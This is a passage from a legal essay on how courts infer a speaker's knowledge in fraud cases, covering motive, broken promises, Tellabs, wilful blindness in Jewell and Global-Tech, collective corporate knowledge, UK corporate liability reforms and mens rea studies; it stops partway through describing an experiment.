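Lord Bramwell suspected that the payments might also have made the four directors less careful about the truth of what they published, because the payments protected them from losing money if the company failed. A motive can therefore explain carelessness as well as lying. Someone with a motive to lie may also tell the truth, which is why the UK Supreme Court in *Hayes* treated the wish to profit as evidence of a false submission but not as proof of one.

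Defendants argue that they had no reason to lie. Sidley reports that courts in 2025 accepted a version of this argument from companies seeking approval for new drugs. The companies argued that a rational company would not knowingly spend money on a drug that was bound to fail, or commit a fraud that would come to light when the regulator refused approval. Investors reply that a rational company might gamble on approval and hide how poor the odds were. Some courts accepted that reply in earlier years, but it did not succeed in 2025.

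Concealment is good evidence that a person knew the fact he hid, but that may not be the fact in dispute. Orlene Adams, the Nebraska house seller, hid earlier leaks but said she thought the problem was fixed. If the buyer had asked whether the basement would leak again, she could have hidden the old damage and still answered honestly. But he asked about past water, so thinking the problem was fixed is a weaker explanation for her answer.

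Leaving something out is more ambiguous than covering it up. The directors' lawyers in *Derry* accepted that hiding the need for the Board of Trade's consent in order to make the shares more attractive would have been fraud. But they argued that the directors had left this requirement out innocently, which Lord Bramwell later accepted. They also pointed out that the prospectus named the special Act, where any reader could have found the requirement.

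### Changed stories and later conduct

Sir Henry Peek's lawyers attacked Pethick, one of the directors, for contradicting himself in the witness box. He testified both that he had thought the Board could not refuse consent if the company met its reasonable requirements and that he had thought the Board had an absolute right to refuse. A witness who changes his account may have invented it and lost track of the details, but Pethick may never have had a clear view of the legal position and have tried to reconstruct one when questioned years later. The trial judge believed him. A change of story is more damaging when it comes just after the other side produces a document disproving the original version.

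Peek's lawyers also used the directors' later conduct against them. The prospectus said "it is fully expected" that steam would save considerable money. The lawyers said the directors had not considered the question at that point, and favoured steam by a majority of only one when they did. Such a close vote is surprising from people who had fully expected a saving. But it is direct evidence only of what they thought when they voted, and they could have learned more about the costs by then. The same difficulty arises whenever a company publishes good news and then corrects it, because the company may have hidden the truth or only just discovered it.

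### Broken promises

A promise implies an intention to perform, so under *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* someone who promises to repay a loan while intending to keep the money commits fraud when he makes the promise. A lender can't prove this from the missed payment alone, because people also break promises they meant to keep when they run out of money, get a better offer or change their minds.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), where a man claimed that a company had promised him a fee for finding a buyer for its land. The court said that a plaintiff who proves only that the defendant did not perform will never reach a jury. He needs further evidence, and the court's examples were that the defendant was insolvent, hastily repudiated the promise, or never tried to perform.

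Even a deliberate breach of contract may not be enough to prove fraud. In 2016 the Second Circuit overturned penalties of more than $1.2 billion in a case about Countrywide, a mortgage lender that had contracted to sell good-quality loans to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government presented evidence that Countrywide later sold them loans it knew were bad. But the government had not proved that anyone at Countrywide intended to break the contracts when the company signed them, and the court held that an intentional breach does not turn an earlier promise into a fraud.

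The most useful evidence therefore dates from the time of the promise. In *Edgington*, that evidence was the debts the company already had when its directors issued the circular. Suppose two borrowers each promise to repay $5,000 in a month and then leave the country without paying. One bought a one-way ticket the day before he made the promise, and the other lost his job two weeks after making it. Both broke the same promise, but only the first borrower's ticket is good evidence that he never meant to repay.

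### Beliefs too implausible to be sincere

A speaker can always claim that he believed what he said, but Lord Herschell said in *Derry* that courts should not accept such claims "blindfold". A claimed belief might have so little basis that this alone would convince a court that the speaker never held it. He said a judge deciding what another person believed can only draw on experience of how people behave and ask whether a reasonable man in the same circumstances would be likely to believe it.

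To infer whether a speaker believed a statement, a judge asks whether a reasonable person could have believed it, which is almost the same question a judge asks when deciding negligence. If a reasonable person might well have believed it, the speaker has a good answer to both fraud and negligence. If no reasonable person would have believed it, the speaker was at least careless, but the judge must still decide whether this speaker believed it. Credulous or hasty people do hold unreasonable beliefs, and under the rule in *Derry* they do not commit fraud by repeating them.

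Judges can easily mistake evidence of fraud for fraud itself. In *Western Bank of Scotland v Addie* (1867), Lord Chelmsford said that a statement based on a belief without reasonable grounds could itself be deceit, because he saw no way to test a speaker's good faith except by considering the grounds for his belief. Herschell replied that Chelmsford had made this mistake. Lord Cranworth had avoided it in the same case. He said that if a little more care would have led a bank's directors to the truth, this might be strong evidence that they did not believe their own statement. They would then be liable because they did not believe it, not because their grounds were poor.

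The Court of Appeal judges in *Derry* later repeated Chelmsford's mistake. Jurors can separate the questions if they have to answer both. In *Taylor v Ashton*, an earlier case against bank directors, the jury found the directors not guilty of fraud but added that they had been grossly negligent, and the court held that gross negligence was not enough to establish fraud.

A factfinder who thinks a belief was absurd may have little evidence that the speaker held it beyond his own word. The best evidence for the speaker is often that he acted on the belief when he stood to lose if it was wrong, as the directors in *Edgington* did when they lent the company their own money.

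### A reasonable interpretation found afterwards

Someone can also make a statement that he doesn't believe but that a reasonable person might have believed. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this situation in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), a case under the False Claims Act. The Act penalises anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, and lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf.

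Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) describes a dispute over the "usual and customary" drug prices that the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid required pharmacies to report in certain circumstances. Whistleblowers alleged that SuperValu and Safeway widely offered customers discounted prices but reported higher ones. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies because "usual and customary" could reasonably refer to the higher prices and no authoritative guidance had warned them against that interpretation. The court considered the companies' actual beliefs irrelevant.

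The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the Act, like the common law of fraud, focuses mainly on what defendants "thought and believed" when they submitted their claims. Suppose a pharmacy lists a drug at $25 but sells it to most customers for $10. The manager thinks $10 is the customary price but reports $25. Years later, the pharmacy's lawyer finds a respectable argument that the customary price was $25. Another manager who believed that argument could have reported $25 honestly, but this one thought the price was $10 when he reported $25.

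Ambiguity can still help a defendant as evidence. The more natural an interpretation is, the easier it is to believe that the company held it at the time. SuperValu argued that its internal and external messages showed it had thought the higher price was the right one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Jury Clears SuperValu of Liability in Whistleblower FCA Prescription Pricing Case*. But a company that was unsure is still liable if it was aware of a substantial risk that its claims were false and submitted them anyway, as Winston & Strawn's *Federal Jury Finds No Liability for SuperValu in FCA Case* (2025) explains.

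The case went to trial in 2025. The jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the government had suffered no damage from them, so the company was not liable (Arnold & Porter, *No Cause for Concern*, 2025). The trial judge later refused the whistleblowers a new trial (Bloomberg Law, *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case*, 2025).

### Comparing explanations: *Tellabs v Makor*

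In American securities fraud cases, a judge has to compare the guilty and innocent explanations before hearing any witnesses. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, the document that begins the lawsuit, on the ground that its allegations would not justify a judgment even if they were true. In most civil cases, the complaint needs only a short and plain statement of the claim. For fraud, the federal rules require a detailed account of the circumstances but let the plaintiff allege knowledge in general terms.

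In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress set a higher standard for investors. Investors must allege specific facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter, and they can't demand the company's internal documents while a motion to dismiss is pending. The Act did not define "strong", and lower courts disagreed about its meaning until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* in 2007.

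Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks. Its shareholders alleged that from December 2000 its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, repeatedly told investors that demand was strong although he knew it was weak. On 19 June 2001 the company disclosed that demand for its main product had dropped significantly. The next day its shares, which had been as high as $67, fell to $15.87. The shareholders cited 27 confidential sources and accused Tellabs of "channel stuffing", or flooding customers with products they did not want. Tellabs answered that the term can also describe legitimate discounts that encourage customers to buy. It added that nobody had alleged that Notebaert sold any shares in the period.

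Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, told judges to assume the allegations are true, consider them all together, and weigh the inference of scienter against innocent explanations. A complaint survives only if a reasonable person would find that inference "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". Vague allegations count against the plaintiff. Personal financial gain may weigh heavily in favour of scienter, but a complaint can survive without alleging any. The Court sent the case back without applying the test, and in 2008 the Seventh Circuit again allowed the suit to proceed.

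Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought that "at least as compelling" was too lenient. He gave the example of a jade falcon stolen from a room to which only A and B had access. With no other evidence, each is equally likely to be the thief, so in his view there is no "strong inference" that it was B. He would have required guilt to be more plausible than innocence.

The majority replied in a footnote that the police and the falcon's owner would find the inference against B quite strong, and certainly strong enough to justify investigating further. It added that the law sometimes allows a plaintiff to win when the probabilities are equal. In *Summers v. Tice*, a man wounded by a gunshot recovered damages from two defendants although he could prove only that they were equally likely to have shot him. Scalia answered that the owner would be judging his own cause, and that *Summers*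 is famous because it departs from the ordinary rule.

Scalia's reading fits ordinary English better, since few people would call a 50 per cent chance a strong inference. The majority's reply makes more sense as a reason for letting a suit continue. Investors at this stage have not seen the company's documents, and a 50 per cent chance of fraud is a good reason to look at them. If the documents add nothing, the investors will lose at trial, where they must prove that scienter is more likely than not. Scalia doubted that the two tests would often produce different results, because competing explanations are rarely equally likely.

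Justice Stevens, dissenting, would have asked only whether there was probable cause to believe that Notebaert acted with scienter. He thought it unlikely that Congress wanted to make a civil suit harder to start than a criminal case. He also thought judges could sometimes recognise a strong inference without considering alternatives, as when a known drug dealer leaves a building with a suspicious package just after a confirmed drug deal. The shareholders' detailed allegations convinced him, including the allegation that customers returned so many products in early 2001 that Tellabs had to lease extra storage space.

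### How often courts dismiss these suits

Defendants filed motions to dismiss in 96 per cent of the securities class actions filed and resolved between 2016 and 2025, according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026), which draws on data from the economic consultancy NERA. Judges ruled on the motion in 73 per cent of those cases, and the rest ended before a ruling. Judges granted 62 per cent of the motions they decided, as The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026) reports. Multiplying the three percentages suggests that judges granted a motion to dismiss in about 43 per cent of all the suits. Of the motions they decided, judges granted another 21 per cent in part and denied 17 per cent entirely, according to Cohen Milstein's *The PSLRA at 30* (2026).

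Flores, Starykh and Velikova's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* reports 155 dismissals and 79 settlements in all of 2025. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) reports 65 dismissals and 40 settlements in the first half of 2026.

These figures cover dismissals on every ground, so the share that failed because of scienter is smaller. Mondaq's *Analyzing Securities Motions to Dismiss* cites an older study by law professor Wendy Gerwick Couture, which found that weak allegations of scienter were by far the most frequently successful ground for dismissal. A suit can fail on this ground even if the investors have a good case that a statement was false. In January 2026, a Texas judge found that investors in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had adequately alleged that two statements were false or misleading. He still dismissed their complaint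 because the facts did not support a strong inference of scienter, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026).

A dismissal of this kind means that the investors' allegations were too weak, not that the court found the speaker honest. Investors usually had to assemble those allegations without the company's documents. It is also hard to predict which allegations will persuade a judge. A study of suits against auditors, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2013), found that most of the "red flags" investors said the auditors had ignored did not consistently influence the rulings, although many courts called such flags the key to alleging scienter.

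### Combining the evidence

Judges and juries rarely put numbers on circumstantial evidence, but an example with invented figures makes it easier to see how several pieces combine. Suppose 1,000 sellers have each overstated the floor area of a building. Of these, 50 knew the true figure and 950 made honest mistakes. The odds that a given seller knew are therefore 50 to 950, or 1 to 19.

Investigators then find that one seller's files contain a surveyor's email giving the true area. Such an email turns up for 60 per cent of the sellers who knew and 10 per cent of those who did not, so it has a likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6. A former colleague also remembers the seller mentioning a smaller figure. Such a witness turns up for 40 per cent of the sellers who knew and 10 per cent of those who did not, so the witness has a likelihood ratio of 4.

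If the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely once we know whether the seller knew, we can multiply the ratios:

1/19 × 6 × 4 = 24/19.

Odds of 24 to 19 give a probability of 24 ÷ (24 + 19), or about 56 per cent. That satisfies the balance of probabilities but probably not the clear and convincing standard, and it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

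If the colleague's memory comes partly from having read the same email, his testimony adds less, because it partly repeats the email. A factor of only 2 would make the odds 12 to 19, a probability of about 39 per cent, and the buyer would fail even on the balance of probabilities. The seller's files and the witness's words are the same in both versions, so the result depends on whether the court notices the overlap. The 27 confidential sources in *Tellabs* raise a similar question, since several people who heard about the same meeting are not independent sources of evidence.

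The starting figure matters just as much. If 20 per cent of the false statements were made knowingly, the same two pieces of independent evidence would give a probability of about 86 per cent that the speaker knew. Courts almost never know this figure, and a judge who hears many fraud cases may have a very different impression of it from a juror who has heard only one.

### Evidence outside the statement

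Most of the evidence in these cases was not in the disputed statement. A court had to find it elsewhere:

- reports the speaker had received, and records he could have consulted
- payments, share sales and other possible motives
- acts of concealment, such as covering up old damage
- other accounts the speaker gave of the same events
- the speaker's later conduct
- his finances and plans when he made a promise
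- messages showing how he understood an ambiguous term at the time

Implausibility is a partial exception. A reader can sometimes tell from a statement alone that few people would believe it, but still needs to know what information the speaker had to decide whether the speaker believed it.

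## Speakers who avoided finding out, and companies in which no one person knew

Circumstantial evidence can show that a speaker knew the truth only if he did know it. Some speakers deliberately avoid learning it. In a company, one employee may know the facts while another makes the statement, so nobody realises it is false. Courts then have to decide whether anything can substitute for actual knowledge.

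### The driver who stopped looking: *United States v Jewell*

The leading American case on wilful blindness is about drugs, but the reasoning applies to any law that requires knowledge. The defendant, Jewell, drove from Los Angeles to Mexico with a friend. They testified that a stranger called Ray approached them in a Tijuana bar and offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered $100 to drive a car back across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed "a void" and did not investigate it. A secret compartment behind the rear seat held 110 pounds of marijuana. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but since he had found nothing, he assumed the border officers wouldn't find anything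 either.

The prosecution had to prove that Jewell "knowingly" imported and possessed the drug. Jurors could have concluded that he was lying and had planned the trip to fetch it, or that he never knew for certain what was in the car. The trial judge told them to convict even in the second case if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth", and they convicted him.

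The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. In the majority opinion in *United States v. Jewell*, Judge Browning (1976) gave two main reasons: that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He supported these with the Model Penal Code, a model statute by the American Law Institute, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

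Judge Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, pointed out that the trial judge had mentioned neither the high probability nor the exception for contrary belief. In his example, a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he has reason to think it contains drugs. Browning agreed that the instruction should have been clearer on both points, but thought it implied them. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both. Under it, jurors also may not find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

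### The two requirements: *Global-Tech v SEB*

The U.S. Supreme Court extended wilful blindness to civil patent suits in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside and patented it in the United States. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer.

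SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. The Court held that this claim required Pentalpha to know that Sunbeam's sales were infringing. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had heard of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. The lower court had been satisfied that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Justice Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, thought this too lenient and set two requirements:

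1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court found enough evidence of both. Pentalpha's president, John Sham, was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack American patent markings. The justices could not "fathom" why he had withheld the information from the lawyer, except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. When asked whether the information would have helped the lawyer, Sham said only that a patent search is not an "easy job".

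A court applying this test still has to infer a belief, though a weaker one than knowledge. Avoidance is easier to prove than belief because it often leaves a trace, such as instructions to a lawyer that omit the most important fact. It is also evidence of the belief, since someone who thinks a patent is unlikely has little reason to hide the copying from the lawyer searching for one.

The test separates wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The seller who overstated a building's floor area because he counted a stairwell twice is negligent if he should have noticed the risk of error but didn't. If he realises the risk is substantial and quotes the figure anyway, he is reckless in the sense Alito used, which comes from the Model Penal Code. He is wilfully blind if he is almost certain that the figure is too high and cancels a surveyor's visit to avoid learning the right one.

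Under *Derry v Peek*, the wilfully blind seller commits deceit because he does not honestly believe the figure, so the court needs no special doctrine of wilful blindness. The doctrine matters more under laws that require knowledge and do not accept recklessness instead, as in *Jewell* and *Global-Tech*.

### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Kennedy was on the Supreme Court by the time of *Global-Tech*, and he dissented alone. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and if Congress requires knowledge, judges should not substitute another state of mind merely because they think it equally bad. He added that a person can believe that a patent problem is highly probable and still conclude that there isn't one. The Model Penal Code makes an exception for such a person, which the majority's two requirements omit.

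Kennedy also doubted that the two states of mind are equally bad. He compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client give false testimony with one who avoids finding out whether her client, who denies being the gunman, is lying. He did not think it obvious that they are equally to blame, and suggested that the answer might depend on why the second lawyer avoids finding out.

The majority answered that it saw no reason to protect people who encourage patent infringement and take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of the patent. Browning had also argued in *Jewell* that if only certainty counted, drug traffickers would make sure their couriers never had it. Many couriers could then truthfully deny knowing what they carried, and a jury could convict them only by wrongly disbelieving them or ignoring the law.

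Kennedy thought existing law could deal with most of these cases, because knowledge does not require certainty and a person's efforts to avoid confirming a fact are evidence that he already knows it. He and Browning both accepted that someone who is nearly certain can "know", but they disagreed about whether a jury may convict a person it thinks was "not actually aware" of the fact.

The argument from equal blame is most persuasive when the person's purpose was to be able to deny knowledge later, as seems likely for both Jewell and Sham. The English scholar Glanville Williams, whom Browning quoted, made that purpose part of the definition of wilful blindness. He warned that any wider definition would make it indistinguishable from negligence in failing to find out. The Supreme Court treated Sham's purpose as evidence but did not require it, so its test could also cover Kennedy's second lawyer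 if she thinks her client is probably lying. Kennedy's moral objection is therefore stronger against the test than against the result in *Global-Tech*.

Neither version covers a manager who hears so little bad news that he never becomes suspicious. He may have had no dishonest purpose, because companies divide up information to get work done.

### An announcement that nobody knew was false

Suppose a company ships $10 million of machines in a quarter and customers send back $2 million of them. A clerk in the returns department knows about the returns. A press officer, working from the shipping records, announces that the company sold $10 million of machines. He has never heard of the returns, and the clerk never sees the announcement. Together they have the information to see that the true figure is $8 million, but neither knows that the company has said anything false. (The example is invented.)

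An investor who bought shares because of the announcement sues the company for fraud. Neither employee lied, so the investor can win only if the company can have a guilty state of mind that none of its employees had.

### Requiring one guilty individual

The Seventh Circuit rejected that idea when it reconsidered the suit in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (Posner, 2008). Judge Posner imagined a clerical worker who accidentally overstates a company's earnings. Managers pass the figure up in good faith, and the chief executive announces it. Even if the executives were careless in missing the mistake, the company has not committed securities fraud.

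Posner adopted a rule from the Fifth Circuit's *Southland* decision (2004). A court looks at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information for it, and does not pool what all the employees know. The investor in the example loses under this rule because the press officer who made the statement believed it, and the clerk who knew about the returns contributed nothing to the announcement.

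If the clerk had knowingly given the press officer a false figure to help the company, *Southland* implies that the company would be liable, even though the press officer was innocent. Posner reached a different result for an employee who embezzles money and hides the theft, so that the company unknowingly overstates its assets. He is dishonest, but he isn't acting on the company's behalf, so the company has not committed fraud.

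The rule keeps fraud separate from carelessness, as *Derry v Peek* requires. But it also means that the more a company separates the people who know the facts from the people who make announcements, the harder it is to prove fraud against it.

### Adding up what employees know

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, was willing to combine employees' knowledge in a criminal case, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987, opinion by Judge Bownes). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and wilfully failing to report them was a crime. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 from one branch. Each time he handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received all the cash at once. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it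 received a grand jury subpoena.

The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communications. Bownes called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge into compartments. He held that a company cannot plead innocence by saying that no single employee put the pieces together.

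Collective knowledge alone was not enough to convict the bank. The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee deliberately failed to file a report or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To decide whether the bank was indifferent, the jury could consider how it had informed its employees of the law and checked whether they obeyed it.

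Adding up the employees' knowledge may also have been unnecessary. A memo and the branch manual both explained that staff should combine multiple transactions. A teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". If the jury believed this, it could have found both the knowledge and the intent in one employee. But it acquitted McDonough, Murphy and the other head teller, and convicted only the bank. The jury may have relied on the bank's collective knowledge and indifference, or it may have been reluctant to convict individuals.

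It is uncertain how far the case applies to fraud, because the employees' combined knowledge was of a legal duty. In the example of the machines, the investor would have to combine one employee's knowledge of the facts with another's knowledge of the announcement. If that were enough for scienter, almost any failure of communication that produced a false statement would be fraud, and the bank's objection would be hard to answer. The rule would be narrower if it also required flagrant indifference. The investor would then have to show, for example, that the company had published wrong sales figures before for the same reason and done nothing about it.

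### Falsehoods too large to be innocent

Posner did allow investors to establish a company's scienter without naming the guilty individual. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs in 2006, when it had sold none. Officials who knew enough about the company to know this was false would have had to approve such a dramatic announcement, so a court can infer that someone at the company knew.

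He used similar reasoning about Tellabs. The company's two main products were the TITAN 5500 and its successor, the TITAN 6500, which Posner compared to Microsoft's Windows XP and Vista. According to the complaint, Tellabs did not ship a single 6500 during the period in dispute, although it told investors in April 2001 that "everything we can build, we are building and shipping". Tellabs's largest customer had halved its orders for the 5500 in January, but in March the chief executive, Notebaert, denied that demand for the 5500 was at all weak. Posner thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that Notebaert was unaware of the problems and was merely repeating what subordinates had told him.

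Tellabs argued that its executives had no reason to lie, since they disclosed the truth within months. Posner answered, much as investors do in drug cases, that a company may hide bad news and gamble on good news arriving in time. He compared this to an embezzler who hopes to replace the money with winnings from the racetrack.

In the General Motors example, the court infers that at least one responsible official knew the truth, because it is too hard to believe that none did, so the example does not involve collective knowledge. This inference would not help the investor in the company that announced $10 million of sales instead of $8 million, because a press officer, and perhaps his superiors, could easily have missed returns of that size. If customers had sent back every machine, it would be much less plausible that the people at the top didn't know.

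### The British reforms

Britain has recently made it easier to convict companies of crimes, without adopting collective knowledge. Under the older rule, a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offence, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. In December 2023 Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes, including fraud, so that a senior manager's offence could also make the company guilty. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the change to all crimes from 29 June 2026. The section applies when a senior manager commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of his authority, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

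Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title. The term probably covers people who play a significant role in decisions about a substantial part of the organisation's activities (Withers). The company can be guilty even if it was the victim of the manager's crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Posner's embezzler, by contrast, did not make his employer liable, although that was a civil case and he was a junior employee. Good compliance procedures are no defence (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026).

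Parliament also created an offence that does not depend on what the company or its managers knew. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation commits a crime if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services on its behalf commits fraud intending to benefit it. Fraud intended to benefit the organisation's clients can also count. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The penalty is a fine. The organisation has a defence if it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any.

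The offence took effect on 1 September 2025. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that prosecutors need not show that directors or senior managers ordered the fraud or knew about it. They must prove to the criminal standard that the employee or other associated person committed fraud, unless that person's conviction already provides evidence of it. The organisation has to prove its defence only on the balance of probabilities.

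Both reforms therefore still depend on a guilty individual. Section 250 widens the group of people whose guilt counts as the company's, and under the 2023 offence the company's procedures matter instead of its state of mind. Neither reform would apply to the false sales announcement, because the clerk and the press officer did not commit fraud. The reforms also leave the civil claim for deceit unchanged.

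### How each rule affects the sharing of information

Suppose, after the false announcement, a compliance officer proposes sending the returns figures every week to everyone who drafts announcements. If this works, future announcements will be accurate and investors will have nothing to sue over. But if the press officer receives the figures and overlooks them, an investor can prove that a contrary report reached him. Where liability requires one guilty individual, a company concerned only with lawsuits may prefer to keep the press officer uninformed. Wilful blindness limits this strategy, because an executive who strongly suspects an announcement is false and avoids looking at the returns data before approving it could be the guilty individual.

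If courts add up employees' knowledge, the company gains nothing by keeping the press officer uninformed, because the law already treats it as knowing about the returns. This gives the company a good reason to adopt the new system. It may also tempt the company to stop counting returns or to discourage employees from writing down problems, since a court can't add up information that nobody has. Requiring flagrant indifference reduces that temptation if courts treat failing to collect obvious information as evidence of it.

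When a falsehood is very large, a court may not believe that executives were ignorant of it. This gives them a reason to check claims about their main products, but little reason to worry about the returns of a minor product.

Under section 250, the weekly figures help the company only if they prevent a senior manager from committing an offence. Under the failure-to-prevent offence, the figures could also form part of the company's defence, so it has reason to look for fraud and record what it did. It can't rely on copying standard procedures, because the Home Office warns that even strict compliance with the guidance may not be enough for a business with unusual risks. But the defence concerns procedures to prevent fraud, so a company could satisfy it while doing little about honest mistakes like the press officer's.

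The authorities are also trying to get information that companies keep to themselves. According to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*, the Serious Fraud Office has given company boards a direct line to its head of legal services to speed up settlement talks. Hours earlier, the government had said it would go ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers for information about misconduct.

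## How accurately people infer what someone knew

A rule about knowledge works only if judges and jurors can tell what the defendant knew. We can't tell from verdicts how often they get this right, because nobody has an independent record of what the defendant was thinking. Researchers have therefore tested people on invented cases.

Malle and Nelson (2003) separate two tasks that such a test might involve: having clear concepts of the mental states the law uses, and inferring those states from behaviour and circumstances, which they call "a formidable task". Someone without clear concepts of these states is unlikely to infer them reliably.

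### Sorting mental states that the story describes

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested the first task using the Model Penal Code, which has shaped the criminal law of most American states. Under the code, a person causes harm purposefully if he wants to cause it and knowingly if he is practically certain that he will. As in *Global-Tech*, a reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person should have noticed the risk but didn't. Someone who fits none of these categories is blameless.

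The researchers wrote five versions of each of 30 three-sentence stories about a man named John. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Only the middle sentence changed between versions, and it described John's state of mind almost explicitly. In the reckless version, for example, he is aware of "a substantial risk" that cyclists will hit the planks. Each of 201 American adults read one version of every story, with the legal definitions in view, and chose the definition that fit best.

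Participants chose the intended answer for 88 per cent of the blameless stories and 78 per cent of the purposeful ones, but for only 50 per cent of the knowing, 48 per cent of the negligent and 40 per cent of the reckless ones. Guessing would have produced about 20 per cent. For the reckless stories, the most common answer was "knowing", at 42 per cent. Across all five mental states, participants averaged about 61 per cent, while nine criminal law professors who sorted the same stories averaged 84 per cent.

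The code itself may cause some of the confusion. Wanting the harm separates purposeful actors from knowing ones, and noticing the risk separates reckless actors from negligent ones. But knowing and reckless actors differ mainly in how likely they think the harm is, and the code gives no probability for "practically certain" or "substantial". Some of the stories meant to show recklessness said that John "realizes it is very likely" that harm will follow, which a reader could reasonably call knowledge.

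People may also recognise the difference between knowledge and recklessness but not think it matters for punishment. In another experiment, 196 participants rated how much punishment John deserved on a scale from 0 to 9. Their ratings for the knowing and reckless versions differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six they punished the reckless John more. In a further experiment, even participants who sorted at least 75 per cent of the stories correctly did not punish John differently for knowing and reckless conduct.

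### Whether better wording helps

Several of the same researchers tried to improve the wording. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments with 1,613 new participants. The researchers first simplified the definitions. The old definition of a reckless person was someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk", which could suggest that a knowing person does not disregard anything. The new one said only that he is aware of a substantial risk. With the new definitions, 96 people sorted 47 per cent of the reckless stories correctly, up from 40 per cent, and 63 per cent of the negligent ones, up from 48. Accuracy on the blameless stories fell from 88 to 78 per cent. The wording may not explain all of these changes, because the researchers had also switched from a survey firm's panel to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where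 people do small tasks for pay.

Rewriting the stories made a bigger difference. When John "realizes it is very likely" that harm will occur but acts anyway, 42 per cent of participants called him reckless, compared with 70 per cent when he "realizes there is some risk". But John also sees a smaller risk in the second version, so that case is further from knowledge and easier to classify. A judge who rewords the jury instructions can't change how much risk the defendant saw.

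Neither change led people to punish knowing actors more than reckless ones. With the simplified definitions, the average rating was 4.9 for knowing and 4.8 for reckless, compared with 5.7 for purposeful and 3.4 for negligent.

### Inferring knowledge from circumstances

The stories in those studies described John's thoughts. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) left them out, so participants had to infer what he knew. Its six experiments used 628 adults recruited through Mechanical Turk and were based on nine offences, including drug trafficking, buying stolen goods, selling alcohol to a minor and insurance fraud. Participants in the earlier studies were asked whether John foresaw a harm, but these participants were asked whether he knew an existing fact, such as whether goods were stolen or an insurance claim contained false information. A court asks the same kind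 of question when it decides whether a seller knew a building's true floor area.

Each offence had four versions. In the drug story, John visits relatives in Mexico, including an uncle who is said to associate with drug dealers, and border agents later find cocaine in his car. The versions gave different evidence of what he knew:

- John opens a duffel bag, looks at the drugs inside and puts it in the trunk.
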